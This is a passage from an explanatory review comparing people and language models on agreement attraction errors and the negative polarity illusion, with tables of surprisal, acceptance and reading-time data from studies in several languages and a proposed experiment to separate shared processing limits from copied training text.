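If people retrieve the wrong noun because it resembles a subject, they should make more agreement errors when that noun's form could mark a subject. Hartsuiker and colleagues found this for German in 2003, where speakers made more errors after the ambiguous article "die" than after the dative "den".

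This effect of ambiguous forms varies across languages. Turk and Neu compared published human results in four languages with the surprisal of one small GPT-2-style model per language. The table shows how much a plural noun lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb, compared with a singular noun.

| Language | Ambiguous form | Unambiguous form | Do people make more errors with the ambiguous form? |
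|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.01 | 0.54 | yes |
| German | 0.60 | 0.66 | yes |
| Russian | 0.54 | 0.04 | yes |
| Turkish | 0.59 | 0.69 | no |

Turk and Neu conclude that the models match people in English, German and Turkish, and partly in Russian. The German figures are nearly equal, so they do not support this. The Turkish result is also inconclusive because its standard errors, 1.23 and 0.85, are larger than the effects, and the test could easily have missed a difference between the two forms. Only the Russian result and, if distance from the verb is not the cause, the English result still support at least a partial match.

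Russian provides a more revealing test because the genitive singular "večerinki" ("of a party") looks exactly like the nominative plural ("parties"), while the genitive plural "večerinok" does not look like a subject. Slioussar (2018) found that Russian speakers made more plural agreement errors after the singular "večerinki" than after the plural "večerinok". The two forms affected the model almost equally.

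The resemblance therefore misled people but hardly affected the model. Turk and Neu suggest that models rely more on the rest of the sentence, which shows that "večerinki" is genitive singular. This is plausible, but with only one model per language, a peculiarity of the Russian model could also explain the result.

### When "ever" seems acceptable

Readers can also briefly accept "ever" after a "no" that does not license it, an effect called the negative polarity illusion. Xiang and colleagues tested it on the same 88 people.

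| Sentence | Accepted | Reading time at "ever" |
|---|---|---|
| No documentaries that the network TV stations have played ... have ever been ... | 87% | 421 ms |
| The documentaries that no network TV stations have played ... have ever been ... | 25% | 439 ms |
| The documentaries that the network TV stations have played ... have ever been ... | 16% | 473 ms |

The misplaced "no" raised acceptance by 9 points, about an eighth of the 71 points that the correct "no" added. Its effect on reading times was much closer to that of the correct "no", 34 milliseconds compared with 52. Researchers usually compare surprisal with reading times, and by that measure the LSTMs that responded at least as strongly to a misplaced "no" as to a correct one differ less from people than the acceptance rates suggest. They still differ in that people reject most of these sentences after reading them.

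Given enough time, people seem to overcome this illusion completely. Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, ran six experiments with about 50 people each, who saw whole sentences and could take as long as they liked. None of the experiments found reliably higher ratings for "The authors that no critics recommended have ever ..." than for the version without "no".

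Readers did rate "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever ..." higher than the same sentence with "many" in both places. Zhang and Gibson think that readers remember words like "few" and "many" imprecisely and may swap them, which would put "few" on the main subject, where it licenses "ever". Swaps should be more common between similar words, so the researchers measured similarity by comparing word vectors from three language models. "Few" and "many" scored 0.83, and "no" and "the" scored 0.52. Across seven pairs of words, too few for a firm conclusion, the illusion tended to be stronger for more similar pairs.

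Xiang and colleagues propose a different cause. When a sentence describes documentaries that no station has played, readers may infer that the opposite is true of other documentaries, and this unspoken negation makes "ever" seem acceptable. In their experiment, people who reported more difficulty with communication on a questionnaire were less prone to the illusion. The correlation was weak (−0.28), but questionnaire scores showed no such link with agreement attraction. The two errors may therefore have different causes in people, and a model that makes both need not make either for the same reason people do.

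The four transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023 resemble people only superficially, because they responded to a misplaced "never" as well as to a misplaced "no". Zhang and Gibson report that "never" or "not" in that position does not mislead people. This fits their account, since a reader is unlikely to swap "never" with "the".

The models also did not share people's more persistent illusions. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to most people even without time pressure, although it makes no literal sense. Only BERT and RoBERTa showed this illusion, and only when the researchers scored the whole sentence instead of the word "have".

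### Shared limits or shared text?

People and models may make similar errors because they have similar processing limits. Both have to keep track of earlier words while new ones arrive, and similar words may interfere with one another. If this is the cause, errors should increase when two dependencies overlap, and a model with a smaller memory should match people better. The Italian experiment supports the first prediction. For the second, von der Malsburg and Padó cite Timkey and Linzen (2023), who reported that a language model with limited memory captures interference in human sentence processing.

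Another possibility is that people and models have learned from the same kind of text. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that writers make attraction errors, which models may have copied. If so, models trained on the same text should make similar errors. The models in their study did resemble others from the same family, but models in a family usually share a design as well as training text.

Correct sequences such as "bikes are" can also mislead a model, so text could cause attraction without copying. Exposure to text explains the polarity illusion in people less well, because extra time removes the illusion without changing what they have read.

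The most common test sentence, "The key to the cabinets are", cannot distinguish these explanations, because interference in memory, copied errors and a preference for common word pairs all make "are" more likely. But the models' response to "never" and their unusual results with relative clauses suggest that many of their errors arise differently from people's, even where the errors overlap.

Researchers could test whether models copy attraction errors from their training text by removing those errors and training a new model on the rest. If the new model showed as much attraction as the original, copying would not be the cause. They could then keep the text the same and vary how many of the earlier words in a sentence the model can access, to see whether a tighter limit makes its errors more like people's.
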